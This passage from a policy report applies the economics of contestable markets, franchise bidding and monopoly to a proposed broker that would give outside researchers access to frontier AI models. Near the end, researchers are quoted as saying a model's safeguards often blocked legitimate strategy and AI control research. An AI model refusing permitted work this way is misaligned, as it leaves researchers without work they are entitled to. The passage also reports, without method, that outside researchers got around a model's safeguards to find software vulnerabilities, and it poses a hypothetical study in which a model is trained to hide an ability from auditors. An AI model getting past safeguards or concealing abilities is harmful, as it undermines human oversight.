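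This is good evidence that a threat can lower prices, but it also shows that airline routes were far from perfectly contestable. In a perfectly contestable market, fares would already have been at cost and Southwest's arrival would have made no difference. Instead, fares before the threat were about 40 per cent higher than after Southwest had settled in. Southwest was already a large airline and could in principle have flown almost anywhere, but incumbents cut fares only when it came close to a particular route, and did not cut them even at nearby airports. When Southwest threatened a route to Chicago Midway, for instance, fares to Chicago O'Hare stayed about the same.

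Goolsbee and Syverson could not establish why the airlines cut their fares early. On 223 routes where Southwest had already announced flights, they found no significant drop before those flights began. That suggests the airlines were trying to deter Southwest where they still could, but the data were too limited to rule out equal cuts whether or not Southwest had announced flights. The airlines did not clearly add seats or flights. They may have been building loyalty among their best customers, as a broker might by offering researchers a cheap multi-year membership when it hears of a rival.

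The closest equivalent to Southwest would be an organisation that already had developers' trust and vetted researchers, and lacked only the agreements to connect them. A government testing institute or a consultancy already working inside a developer might qualify. A new company with rented enclaves and no agreements probably would not worry a sole broker much.

### Developers can refuse an entrant

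A new broker would have to negotiate with developers for access to their models, as Southwest had to negotiate with airport authorities for gates. A developer has less reason than an airport to welcome newcomers, because each additional broker requires another security assessment and adds another place from which the developer's model could leak.

A single developer's refusal could stop a rival from replacing the incumbent broker, because many researchers would want to compare several companies' models. If each of five developers independently had a 70 per cent chance of approving a new broker within a year, the chance that all five would approve it would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. An entrant approved by three of the five could serve some projects, but researchers who needed the other two companies' models would have to stay with the incumbent.

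Developers could discipline the broker themselves by threatening to leave, but they might not want what researchers want. A researcher might want lower fees and freedom to publish, while a developer might want stricter review of results. A broker with five developers and 40 institutions would lose far more if a developer left than if an institution did. Developers' power could therefore make a sole broker more careful with secrets but less willing to stand up for researchers in disputes over redactions.

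RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* criticises developers for setting the terms of access as they go along. It asks who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what recourse is open to those who are excluded. Developers could make the market more contestable by answering those questions for brokers. If they published a security standard and agreed to admit any broker that met it, an entrant could at least estimate its chances before spending money.

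The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission's AI Office require access to general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf. That could give an outside organisation access without the developer's invitation, but only for the office's own evaluations.

### Governments can refuse one too

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for work on defending computer systems. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States.

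According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5.21 pm, covered the company's own foreign employees and included no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

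On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

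The order is no longer in force, but the AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to require licences again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, which include working with the government on security for future models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce.

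An order like this would weaken the threat of entry. A British or French broker could not have offered either model to its own staff or to most of its researchers while the order was in force, so it would have been no threat to an American incumbent. Where a government approves organisations one by one, a newcomer also needs approval that the incumbent already has.

Vetting could partly protect a broker from such an order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. A broker would already know every researcher's nationality, so a developer could cut off only the foreign nationals. An entrant could keep the same records, but only for researchers it had already vetted.

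A US rule of November 2026 is less of an obstacle. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule restricts remote use of advanced chips by companies based in China and certain other countries, including use through an intermediary. It covers computing power, not access to models. It applies to data centres that provide such companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, while each of the enclave pilots used one H100.

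### Entry that raises the total cost

A rival can sometimes enter profitably even though its entry raises the total cost of the service. Suppose a broker handles 100 simple projects at a cost of $10,000 each and 20 deep ones, which involve work on a model's internals, at $150,000 each. With a joint fixed cost of $3 million, its total cost is $1 million + $3 million + $3 million, or $7 million. The broker covers this by charging the same fee for every project, about $58,300.

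A rival sets up a plainer service for simple projects only, with a fixed cost of $1 million. Serving 100 simple projects costs it $2 million, including the fixed cost, so it can break even at $20,000 each. All 100 teams switch. The first broker still has to pay its $3 million fixed cost and $3 million for the deep projects, so it has to charge $300,000 for each deep project. The total cost of serving all the projects has risen from $7 million to $8 million.

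The simple projects save about $3.8 million in total, and the deep ones pay about $4.8 million more. The $1 million difference is the rival's fixed cost. The rival might offer something in return, such as faster review, but it could attract every simple project without it.

The uniform fee caused the problem because simple projects were paying almost three times what a separate service would charge, while each deep project paid far less than its marginal cost. The broker could have kept the rival out by charging simple projects no more than $20,000. Each deep project would then have had to pay $250,000 to cover the remaining $5 million.

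| Fee for a simple project | Fee for a deep project | Could a rival enter at a profit? |
|---|---|---|
| $58,300 | $58,300 | Yes, by taking the simple projects |
| $25,000 | $225,000 | Yes, by taking the simple projects |
| $20,000 | $250,000 | No |
| $15,000 | $275,000 | No |
| $10,000 | $300,000 | No |
| $5,000 | $325,000 | Yes, by taking the deep projects |

All six pairs of fees cover the broker's costs, but only the three in the middle are sustainable. The table assumes that a rival for the deep projects would need the full $3 million platform. If a $2.5 million platform were enough, the rival could serve those projects for $275,000 each, and the broker would have to charge simple projects at least $15,000 to keep the deep fee low enough to deter the rival.

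The threat of entry would thus push up the price of the work that most needs a broker. A deep project would cost more than four times as much under the sustainable fees as under the uniform fee. Some teams would drop out, and the rest would have to share the fixed cost. If half of the 20 teams with deep projects dropped out and the fee for simple projects stayed at $20,000, the other ten would have to pay $350,000 each.

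Outside money could solve this. If a funder paid the $3 million fixed cost, the broker could charge $10,000 for simple projects and $150,000 for deep ones, and the rival with the $1 million fixed cost could not undercut it. The broker would need a subsidy of about $3.8 million a year to charge $20,000 for simple projects and keep the deep fee at $58,300.

### When no fees will keep rivals out

Gerald Faulhaber showed in 1975 that a supplier with shared costs may be unable to find prices under which no group of customers subsidises another. In 1977 John Panzar and Robert Willig showed that a natural monopoly open to entry may therefore have no set of fees that covers its costs without attracting entrants, even though one supplier is cheapest.

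Suppose there are three similar research groups. Serving any one of them costs $1 million, serving any two together costs $1.4 million, and serving all three together costs $2.2 million. Adding the third group costs more than adding the second because the broker needs a second secure room and more staff. Serving all three together is still cheapest, since serving two together and one separately costs $2.4 million and serving each separately costs $3 million.

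Call the three groups' fees *x*, *y* and *z*. To cover its costs, the broker needs

*x* + *y* + *z* = 22.

To keep out a rival that would serve only two of the groups, it must charge no pair more than 14:

*x* + *y* ≤ 14, *x* + *z* ≤ 14 and *y* + *z* ≤ 14.

Adding the last three conditions gives 2(*x* + *y* + *z*) ≤ 42, so the fees can total at most 21. The broker needs 22, so no set of fees meets all the conditions.

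If the broker charges each group 7.33, a rival can offer to serve two of them for 7.2 each and make a profit of 0.4. The third group then has to pay 10 for its own service, and the total cost rises to 24. This arrangement would not last either, because the third group could offer to share a broker with one of the other two, paying 7.5 itself and leaving its partner to pay 6.5. Both would be better off, but the group left behind would have to pay 10 and would have the same reason to break up the new pair.

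The same thing can happen when all projects are alike. In the earlier example of rising average cost, a single supplier is cheapest for up to 14 projects, but its average cost is lowest at 10. With 12 projects, it has to charge 25.33 each to cover its costs. A rival could take ten of them by charging just over 25 each, leaving two that would cost 114 in total to serve. The total cost of serving all 12 would rise from 304 to 364.

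Under the main assumptions of the cost comparison, a broker's average cost would keep falling as it took on more projects, so a single fee equal to average cost would keep rivals out if all projects were alike. Rivals could enter if some projects cost more than others, or if the broker had grown a little too big to manage easily.

An incumbent could use this argument to ask for legal protection from rivals. Shepherd, in *Concepts of Competition and Efficient Policy in the Telecommunications Sector*, noted that several economists connected with the Bell System had put forward the ideas of both sustainability and contestability. Protection would stop wasteful entry, but it would also remove any restraint from the threat of entry. In the three-group example, a subsidy of 1 would make this protection unnecessary. The broker could then charge each group 7, and no rival could serve any two of them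 for less than the 14 they already paid.

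## Bidding for the right to be the only broker

A rival that enters a market uninvited has to spend money on reviews and agreements before it has any customers. In franchise bidding, suppliers first compete for the right to be the only one for a set period, and only the winner builds the service.

In 1859 the British reformer Edwin Chadwick distinguished competition "for the field" from competition "within the field of service". The economist Harold Demsetz revived the idea in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968). He accepted that economies of scale could leave a market with one producer, but denied that this explained high prices. Many firms can bid for a contract that only one of them will carry out, and a firm that asks too high a price will lose to a lower bidder.

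### How bidding would set the fee

Suppose a funder offers a five-year contract to handle 200 projects a year to the organisation that asks for the lowest fee per project. Three organisations are interested. The most efficient could do the work for $92,500 a project, the average cost in the earlier example, and the others for $96,000 and $105,000. If the bidding is open and continues until only one bidder is left, the most efficient organisation wins at just under $96,000. It earns up to $700,000 a year because its costs are lower than its nearest rival's. Researchers pay about $24,000 less per project than they would to an unchallenged broker charging $120,000.

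The funder has to award the contract to the bidder offering the lowest fee. If it sold the contract to whoever paid the most for it, an efficient bidder planning to charge $120,000 would expect a monopoly profit of $5.5 million a year. That bidder could offer the funder most of the profit, but researchers would pay as much as before.

Even the winning fee of $96,000 would deter some worthwhile projects, since each extra project costs only $60,000. A team whose project was worth $80,000 would not pay it. The funder could instead fix the fee at $60,000 and ask for bids on the annual grant needed to cover the remaining costs, which would be about $6.5 million for the most efficient organisation. The grant would also protect the winner if few projects arrived. With a $96,000 fee, no grant and only 60 projects, it would lose about $4.3 million a year.

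Demsetz's argument requires several able bidders who do not collude and can all obtain what the job needs. For a broker, that includes the developers' consent. If the developers would work with only one of the three organisations, the other two could not make credible bids, so the developers would have to agree beforehand to connect whichever qualified bidder won.

### Williamson's reply and the Oakland franchise

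The economist Oliver Williamson thought his colleagues had dismissed regulation too readily. In *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976), he examined what would happen to a franchise before and after the auction.

Bids are hard to compare unless every bidder offers the same service. One broker might ask for $95,000 and promise a decision within two weeks, while another asks for $88,000 and promises "prompt" decisions. The funder would have to judge whether the two-week promise was worth an extra $7,000 without knowing how long "prompt" decisions would take.

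The contract also has to still work after events that nobody foresaw. A broker that signed in early 2026 is unlikely to have planned for the US order that cut off foreign nationals' access that June. A shorter contract means the parties have less to foresee, but it gives the winner less reason to pay for improvements that a successor would inherit.

At renewal, the incumbent knows what the work costs and already has trained staff and working relationships. Rivals may decide that a bid isn't worth preparing, so the second contest can be much weaker than the first.

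Williamson's example was cable television in Oakland, California. Cable is a natural monopoly within a town, because the cost of laying the wires is spread over more homes as more subscribe. When Oakland invited bids in 1970, a local company called Focus Cable offered a basic service for $1.70 a month. One rival bid $3.48, and TelePrompTer, a national company, bid $5.95. TelePrompTer then became the majority partner in Focus. The contest had not covered the price of a fuller package of channels, which most customers bought. Construction ran late and cost more than Focus had planned, and fewer homes subscribed than it had expected, so it asked for easier terms. Cancelling the franchise would have risked a lawsuit and an interruption to the service, so the city renegotiated and accepted a smaller system.

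A broker could gain similar leverage. Suppose the winner asks for a higher fee after one year. On the earlier figures, replacing it would cost $1.7 million in new reviews and connections. If the change also stopped work for six months, the 100 projects due in that time would wait 13 weeks on average, which would cost their teams $6.5 million at $5,000 a week. The total of $8.2 million comes to $10,250 for each of the 800 projects left in the contract, so the broker could charge up to that much more per project than a replacement would before it was worth replacing.

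Bidders who expected this would bid low to win and raise the fee later. If they all expected it equally, competition would lower the first year's fee enough that researchers paid no more over the five years. In practice some organisations are better at renegotiating than others, so the contract might go to the best negotiator instead of the best broker.

The legal scholar and economist Victor Goldberg made a similar case in 1976. Crocker and Masten (1996) trace much of transaction-cost economics, the study of what it costs to make and enforce agreements, to this dispute over franchise bidding and regulation.

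Other contests have gone better than Oakland's. London Underground, which runs the city's metro, held a contest for a 30-year contract to operate, maintain and renew its electricity network. *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* reports that the Oakland problems did not arise there, and concludes that bidding for a natural monopoly service can be feasible and advantageous. One likely reason is that a metro operator can state what it needs from a power supply and notice at once when the supply fails. A funder could state some of what it needs from a broker just as clearly.

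### What a contract with a broker could specify

A funder could write measurable terms for most of a broker's routine work. The figures below are illustrations.

| Subject | Possible term | How a broker could comply and still serve researchers badly |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $60,000 a project, rising with a published wage index | Charge extra for help that researchers thought the fee covered |
| Speed | A decision on 90% of complete applications within 20 working days | Declare difficult applications incomplete |
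| Uptime | Enclaves available 99.5% of the time, which allows about 3.7 hours of outage a month | Keep old, awkward software running reliably |
| Security | An outside review every year, and notice of any breach within 24 hours | Refuse any project that looks risky |
| Publication | Comments on a draft paper within 15 working days | Take the developer's side in every dispute |

Fair judgement of unusual proposals is much harder to specify in a contract. Suppose a team wants to train a frontier model to conceal an ability, to see whether auditors can find it. The project might expose a serious weakness in safety testing, or it might produce a model that nobody should keep. Careful reviewers could disagree, so the contract can't state the right answer in advance. If the funder set a minimum approval rate, the broker could meet it by approving easy projects or by being careless. If the funder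 instead penalised only security incidents, the broker would have a strong incentive to refuse such projects.

Economists call this kind of quality observable but not verifiable. The funder can see that the broker turns down too many original ideas, but cannot prove a breach of contract to a court. *Contestable Licensing* (Neeman and Orosel, 2004) proposes a scheme for such cases. A company holds an exclusive licence only until another company offers to pay more for it, and a regulator oversees the arrangement. This produces efficient outcomes in their model. It is an attractive way to license a broker because the funder would not have to prove misconduct before changing brokers. It would work less well if changing brokers stopped research for months.

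The funder could also regulate how the broker makes decisions. It could require written reasons for every refusal, allow appeals to an outside panel, and send a random sample of proposals to independent reviewers without telling them what the broker decided. If those reviewers would have approved half of the refused proposals, then at renewal the funder would have good evidence that the broker was refusing too many.

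### One contractor for American organ transplants

The US Congress created the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network in 1984 to match donated organs with patients. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, gave the first contract to run it to a nonprofit, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), in 1986. UNOS was the sole contractor until 2024, according to *Organ Transplantation* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. UNOS kept the national waiting list, ran the matching software, supported the committees that wrote the rules and handled complaints about safety. Hospitals carried out 41,119 transplants from deceased donors in 2024, and more than 100,000 people were waiting in May 2025.

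In January 2021 engineers from the US Digital Service, a government technology team, concluded that the system needed to be "vastly restructured". The Gazette reports that the network then cost about $64 million a year, most of it paid from patient fees. UNOS treated its millions of lines of code as a trade secret and had said the government would have to pay $55 million for it if it ever gave the contract to someone else. According to FedScoop's *US Digital Service calls for outdated organ transplant system's shakeup*, UNOS had turned down nearly 100 federal requests to audit the code. The engineers recommended a separate competition for the technology contract, worth $248 million.

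The same review found that the system had been down for a total of 17 days since 1999, an availability of roughly 99.8 per cent over about 21 years. A government relying on an uptime clause would have had few grounds for complaint, even though doctors had said for years that the technology was archaic. According to FedScoop, a witness who had asked for improvements told a Senate hearing in August 2022 that UNOS had consistently replied that its technology staff "did not have the bandwidth".

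UNOS disputed the findings. Its chief executive, Brian Shepard, said that the review was a draft, according to IBJ's *Thousands of lives depend on a transplant network*. A former White House official involved in the review replied that such reports routinely carry that label. UNOS also said that HRSA's own audits had not found the same problems, and that the system helped make over 41,000 transplants possible each year while fending off three million hacking attempts a day. After the hearing, UNOS (2022) accused the senators of misunderstanding the role the government had given it.

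HRSA's audits are weaker evidence than they may seem. In December 2024 the inspector general of HRSA's parent department concluded that a moderately skilled attacker could seriously harm the matching system. The inspector general also found that HRSA had not adequately overseen UNOS's compliance with security standards. HRSA had carried out all four of the inspector general's recommendations by December 2025.

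HRSA's dependence on UNOS was even clearer in its performance evaluations. Federal agencies have to evaluate contractors every year, but GAO found that HRSA had completed no evaluations of UNOS for the four years from October 2020. HRSA staff told the auditors they had chosen not to because UNOS was the only operator of a critical system and they feared that a bad rating would disrupt contract renewals and patient services. In 2025 newly appointed officials drafted three of the missing evaluations, which UNOS contested.

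Complaints from the public had little more effect. A former employee of the organisation that recovered organs in Kentucky raised concerns about its practices, and the network closed the case without requiring any changes. HRSA reopened the case and reviewed 351 authorised donations that the organisation had not completed. HRSA found at least 28 patients who might not have been dead when staff began the process of recovering their organs.

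UNOS also charged hospitals an optional fee for reports and analysis, which brought in about $9.6 million in the 2024 financial year, a tenth of its revenue. GAO questioned whether the main contract already covered some of this work. Hospitals received a separate invoice for each fee, but a hospital association told the auditors that many members did not know which services each fee covered. A sample invoice did not mention that the second fee was optional. UNOS (2026) replied that it and HRSA had explained the difference clearly, and that it agreed with GAO's recommendations.

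### What changed after 2023

The Securing the U.S. Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Act, which became law on 22 September 2023, allowed HRSA to divide the work among several contractors. It also allowed HRSA to separate the network's board from its contractor, because the same people had until then sat on both boards. HRSA (2024) announced the first awards to several contractors in September 2024.

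HRSA's *Modernizing the Nation's Organ Donation, Procurement, and Transplantation System* and later announcements show that the agency divided one transplant network by function. The law did not create rival networks.

| Work | Who does it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Matching system and official data | UNOS |
| Support for the board | American Institutes for Research |
| Patient safety and compliance | General Dynamics Information Technology, with Arbor Research |
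| Public telephone line | Guidehouse |
| Coordination of the contractors | PCI Professional Services, which replaced Summome |
| Collection of patient registration fees | HRSA |

HRSA has not yet replaced UNOS as operator of the organ-matching system, which gave UNOS its leverage. In December 2025 it extended UNOS's contract for up to a year, in four three-month periods ending no later than 29 December 2026. The official justification, reproduced in GovernmentContracts' *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN)* (2025), was "unusual and compelling urgency", an exception that lets an agency skip a full open contest. SAM Daily's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN)* (2025) lists the award at $48,673,464. UNOS (2026) still describes the matching system as its proprietary software. In August, Vitek (2026) reported in *The OPO Rule and Your Hospital's Business Model*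 that UNOS retained the matching system while HRSA rebuilt the network's data systems.

Moving the other work has been slow. UNOS stopped supporting patient-safety reviews and policy committees on 29 December 2025. HRSA's *Continuity of Patient Safety Activities for the OPTN* promised new contracts in the first few months of 2026 and said the agency would handle safety complaints itself until then. HRSA awarded the safety work on 29 May, at $8.6 million for up to a year (HRSA, 2026). It announced the contract for policy and committee support on 27 July, seven months after UNOS stopped (HRSA, 2026). UNOS had complained that HRSA refused to include terms for a handover, which left UNOS without authority to help its successors (UNOS, 2025). UNOS had an interest in making the change look dangerous, but its point about the missing terms is fair.

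Patients and hospitals have seen little benefit from the change so far. Opening the network to competition has not yet lowered the registration fee. HRSA (2026) approved an increase from $1,036 to $1,268 per patient, or 22 per cent, from October 2026 to pay for new policies and government directives. The increase doesn't show that several contractors cost more than one, because the work grew as well. HRSA has gained more control over complaints and billing, and the network has an independent board. GAO found in January 2026 that HRSA still had no detailed plan for the next phase.

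### Where the comparison fails

Hospitals that perform transplants must belong to the network to take part in Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, whereas developers could leave a broker whenever their contracts allowed. UNOS also held its position partly because the law before 2023 provided for one contract covering the whole network. The case is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to replace an established contractor than of how well open bidding works.

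Organ matching is also far more urgent than most research. A hospital generally has one hour to respond to a first offer of an organ, so a failed software change could cost lives within a day. Most research projects could wait a few weeks. A funder that threatened to replace its broker would therefore have less to fear, except when researchers were testing a model shortly before its release.

A broker built on the free PySyft software would own less of what a successor would need than UNOS did, unless it kept its own additions private.

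A sole broker would be harder to supervise than a transplant organisation in one respect, because the government would have no other brokers to compare it with. The government certifies 55 regional organisations to recover organs, each with an exclusive territory, and can compare their results. According to Crowell & Moring's *D.C. District Court Upholds CMS's 2020 Organ Procurement Rule* (2026), organisations whose rates of donation and transplantation reach the level of the top quarter keep their territories automatically. Those that fall short of that level but reach the median must compete to keep theirs, and those below the median lose their certification. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026) reports that a rule finalised on 3 November should open 35 territories to competition. Lawsuits over the ranking continue.

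Officials can hold this contest because dozens of organisations do the same job and their results can be counted. A sole broker would have no peers to be compared with, and a funder could not count fair decisions the way officials count transplants.

### Who would own what at a handover

A funder that wanted real competition at renewal would have to settle in the first contract who owns the broker's main assets, before the winner had any leverage.

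| Asset | If the broker alone controls it | What the first contract could require |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave machines | A successor rents its own | A published configuration that anyone can reproduce |
| Additions to the software | A successor has to buy or rewrite them | Publication under the same free licence |
| Vetting records | A successor repeats the checks, at a cost of $1 million for 50 teams | Researchers' permission to transfer the records, requested when they apply |
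| Developer agreements | A successor negotiates five new ones | Agreements that the awarding body signs, with the broker as its operator |
| Past decisions on proposals | A successor starts without precedents | Regular copies to the awarding body |

Attestation would let developers confirm that a successor was running the same software, but they would still have to assess its staff and security. A developer is unlikely to accept a successor without reviewing it, but it might agree to accept one that passed a defined review within a fixed time.

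The contract should also pay the old broker to keep working while the new one starts. Six months of overlap would duplicate about $3.25 million in fixed costs, half of what research teams would lose in a six-month stoppage under the earlier assumptions.

Choosing who awards the contract is harder. If the developers awarded it, they could get each other to take part, but they would be choosing the organisation that handles disputes between themselves and their critics. A government could back its choice with legal powers, though mostly within its own borders, and it might favour its own researchers. Charitable funders have less of a conflict of interest and would pay much of the cost, but they can't make a developer take part.

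A group of funders could run the contest, with researchers on the selection panel, after developers had committed to a published security standard. Developers could then reject a bidder for failing the standard but not for being too helpful to researchers. The funders would need their own technical staff to check the broker's performance each year, and no member of the broker's board could sit on the panel.

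## Fees, service quality and speed under one broker or several

Once a single broker is in place, researchers depend on it and may pay too much, get worse service than they would choose, or wait too long for a decision. Under the earlier assumptions, a second broker would cost $6.5 million a year, so competition is worth paying for only if it reduces these losses by more than that each year.

### What a sole broker would charge

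The earlier examples kept demand at 200 projects a year whatever the fee. In practice some teams would drop out as the fee rose. Suppose the number of projects is

*q* = 385 − 2*p*,

where *p* is the fee in thousands of dollars. At $92,500, the fee that just covers an efficient broker's costs, 200 teams apply, and each extra $1,000 loses two of them. With fixed costs of $6.5 million and a marginal cost of $60,000 a project, a broker that wants the highest profit charges $126,250.

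| Fee | Projects a year | Broker's surplus | Value of the projects minus all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 (marginal cost) | 265 | −$6.5m | $11.1m |
| $92,500 (average cost) | 200 | 0 | $10.0m |
| $126,250 (highest profit) | 132 | $2.3m | $6.7m |

Compared with average-cost pricing, the fee that maximizes profit reduces total value by $3.3 million a year, because nearly 70 teams give up projects that were worth more than they cost to run. The teams that stay pay about $4.5 million more, but that money goes to the broker and isn't part of the loss.

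The economist Abba Lerner published the general rule in 1934. The most profitable fee satisfies

(*p* − *c*)/*p* = 1/*ε*,

where *c* is the marginal cost and *ε* is the percentage of customers lost when the fee rises by 1 per cent. In the example *ε* is 1.9 at the highest-profit fee, so a little over half the fee is mark-up. If *ε* were 1.5, the broker would charge $180,000, three times its marginal cost. Researchers who write the fee into a grant application may well be that insensitive to it.

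A nonprofit broker can collect a surplus, though it cannot pay it out to owners. If its managers want to support as many projects as possible, they charge $92,500. If they want money for other programmes or better offices, they have the same reason as a company to charge $126,250. Evidence from American hospitals suggests that nonprofits use their market power. By 1994, nonprofit hospitals with little competition charged significantly higher prices than those with more, according to the literature review in *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2000).

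If developers paid instead of researchers, the broker would be much less able to overcharge, since any of the five developers could leave. But under the same demand formula, a service that was free to researchers would attract 385 applications, 120 of them for projects worth less than they cost. Accepting all 385 would cost $29.6 million. Somebody would have to choose which projects went ahead, and the developers would expect a say because they were paying.

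When a charitable or public funder pays, the form of payment matters as much as the amount. Under a fixed annual grant of $18.5 million, each project costs the broker $60,000 and brings in nothing, so the broker gains by doing fewer. If the funder instead pays $92,500 per project and no grant, the broker earns $32,500 above marginal cost on each project it approves, which rewards carelessness. The arrangement described earlier, a grant for the fixed costs plus $60,000 per project, avoids both problems but gives the broker little reason to cut its costs.

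### Quality for the customer about to leave

In 1975 the economist Michael Spence showed that a monopolist tends to choose the wrong quality as well as the wrong price. It judges an improvement by its value to the customer closest to leaving, because that customer limits what it can charge, but the total benefit to customers depends on the improvement's value to the average customer.

Suppose a broker can decide applications in eight weeks, or in two weeks for an extra $15,000 a project. Half of its 200 teams are in a hurry.

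| Teams | Number | Value of a project decided in 8 weeks | Value of a project decided in 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 100 | $100,000 | $105,000 |
| Hurried | 100 | $110,000 | $150,000 |

With slow decisions, the broker can charge every team $100,000 and earn $8 million a year after marginal costs. With quick decisions, it could charge every team only $105,000, because the unhurried teams would leave at any higher fee, and it would earn $6 million. If it made quick decisions and served only the hurried teams, at $150,000 each, it would earn $7.5 million. It therefore makes every team wait eight weeks. But quick decisions are worth $22,500 more than slow ones to the average team and cost $15,000 more per team, so the slow service wastes $1.5 million a year.

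If the teams closest to leaving were the ones in a hurry, perhaps doctoral students with a deadline, a broker would instead spend more on speed than the average team thought it was worth.

Selling two speeds would solve this problem but give the broker a reason to keep the standard service slow. The broker could keep the standard service at $100,000 and offer an express service at $140,000, the highest price at which the hurried teams would choose it. This arrangement is efficient, and the broker collects the whole gain of $2.5 million. But suppose better scheduling could speed up standard decisions at no cost, and that this was worth $20,000 to a hurried team and $2,000 to an unhurried one. The broker could add $2,000 to the standard fee, but it would have to cut the express fee to $122,000 to stop the hurried teams switching to the standard service. Making the free improvement would therefore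 reduce its income by $1.6 million a year.

Two competing brokers could each offer one speed, but they would spend $6.5 million to gain $2.5 million. A funder could get most of that gain for much less by writing a decision time into the sole broker's contract.

### Slack and complaints

Spence's monopolist makes careful choices, but others have thought that monopolists stop trying. The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". Harvey Leibenstein built a 1966 article around the idea, using the term "X-efficiency" for how well an organisation uses what it has. Arnold Harberger had estimated in 1954 that monopoly pricing cost the United States less than a tenth of 1 per cent of national income, but Leibenstein thought that poor management cost far more. One of his examples was two oil refineries in Egypt, less than half a mile apart. For years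 workers at one had produced nearly twice as much as those at the other, until new managers began to close the gap with the same workforce.

The broker example fits his argument. Charging the highest-profit fee wastes $3.3 million a year, while a sole broker that spent a fifth more than necessary on 200 projects would waste $3.7 million. A nonprofit is especially likely to overspend, because slack is one of the few ways its managers can benefit from a monopoly.

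George Stigler objected in 1976 that much of what Leibenstein called inefficiency was people pursuing goals other than output, such as an easier working day. That is a fair point about accounting, but customers still pay for the easier day.

A broker's slack would probably mean delays for researchers. In the earlier queueing example, four projects arrive each week, the reviewers can finish five, and the average project takes a week. Review at $30,000 a project costs $6 million a year. If the broker cut its review staff by a tenth, it would save $600,000 a year, and the average time would double to two weeks. With no rival and no contractual deadline, the broker would keep that saving, while the extra delay would cost researchers $1 million a year at $5,000 per team per week.

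In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman argued that customers can put pressure on a failing organisation by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. Economists had mostly studied exit. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railway served its customers badly even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about quality moved their goods to the lorries, so the railway lost its most effective critics, while public money covered its losses.

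The best-known evaluators can already negotiate directly with developers, as METR has. If they did so while university groups used the broker, the broker would hear few complaints from powerful users. A second broker would make this worse if it attracted the most demanding teams and left the first with teams that had no alternative.

### Why a broker would refuse too much

The people who decide on applications to a broker have more to lose from a wrong approval than from a wrong refusal. If they approve a project and the model leaks, developers, officials and journalists will all ask why they approved it, but hardly anyone will know if they refuse a project that would have found a dangerous flaw.

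Suppose a project would produce knowledge worth $200,000 and carries a one in 1,000 chance of a leak that would cost $50 million. The expected loss is $50,000, a quarter of the benefit, so the project should go ahead. But the broker suffers only part of the loss and receives only a small part of the benefit. If a leak would cost the broker $10 million in lost contracts, its expected loss is $10,000, and if a successful study would improve its reputation by only $5,000, it will refuse the project. A broker with these shares of the loss and benefit would approve only projects whose benefits were at least eight times their expected harm.

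A second broker would give refused teams another chance, including teams with dangerous projects. If each broker wrongly refused 20 per cent of good projects, and their mistakes were independent, only 4 per cent of good projects would be refused by both. If each also wrongly approved 2 per cent of dangerous projects, nearly 4 per cent of those would be approved by at least one. In practice, the mistakes would not be independent, because both brokers would fear the same bad publicity.

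Brokers could stop applicants from shopping around by sharing their refusals, but a broker that knew of an earlier refusal would be even more reluctant to approve an application. A funder could write an appeal panel into a sole broker's contract, which would provide a second opinion for far less than $6.5 million a year. The panel's members would also have less to lose from a leak than the broker's managers.

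### What researchers report now

Each developer runs its own access arrangements, so researchers already deal with several gatekeepers. Having several has not made access quick or predictable, because a team that needs to study Claude cannot use GPT instead.

The best record of recent complaints is the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, an online post from about the end of June 2026. The post argued that outside safety researchers should have the same models as developers' own staff, and predicted that safeguards would not be much of an obstacle. Several researchers replied that safeguards were already an obstacle. One said cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge problem for work on AI control, which studies how to keep an untrustworthy model from doing damage. Another, at the research organisation Forethought, said Claude Fable 5 had blocked strategy work "reasonably often"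 in about five days of use, though it consisted of reviewing documents and thinking through problems.

Access to models without these safeguards was uneven. METR had it when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release, but a commenter reported that Apollo Research did not have it for Fable 5. OpenAI and Anthropic both let organisations apply for looser cybersecurity restrictions, but the same commenter knew of no similar scheme for research on AI development itself. Another commenter recalled that in about 2023 outsiders could get the base version of GPT-4 by sending a Slack message, and said that access to an unreleased model might now need government approval.

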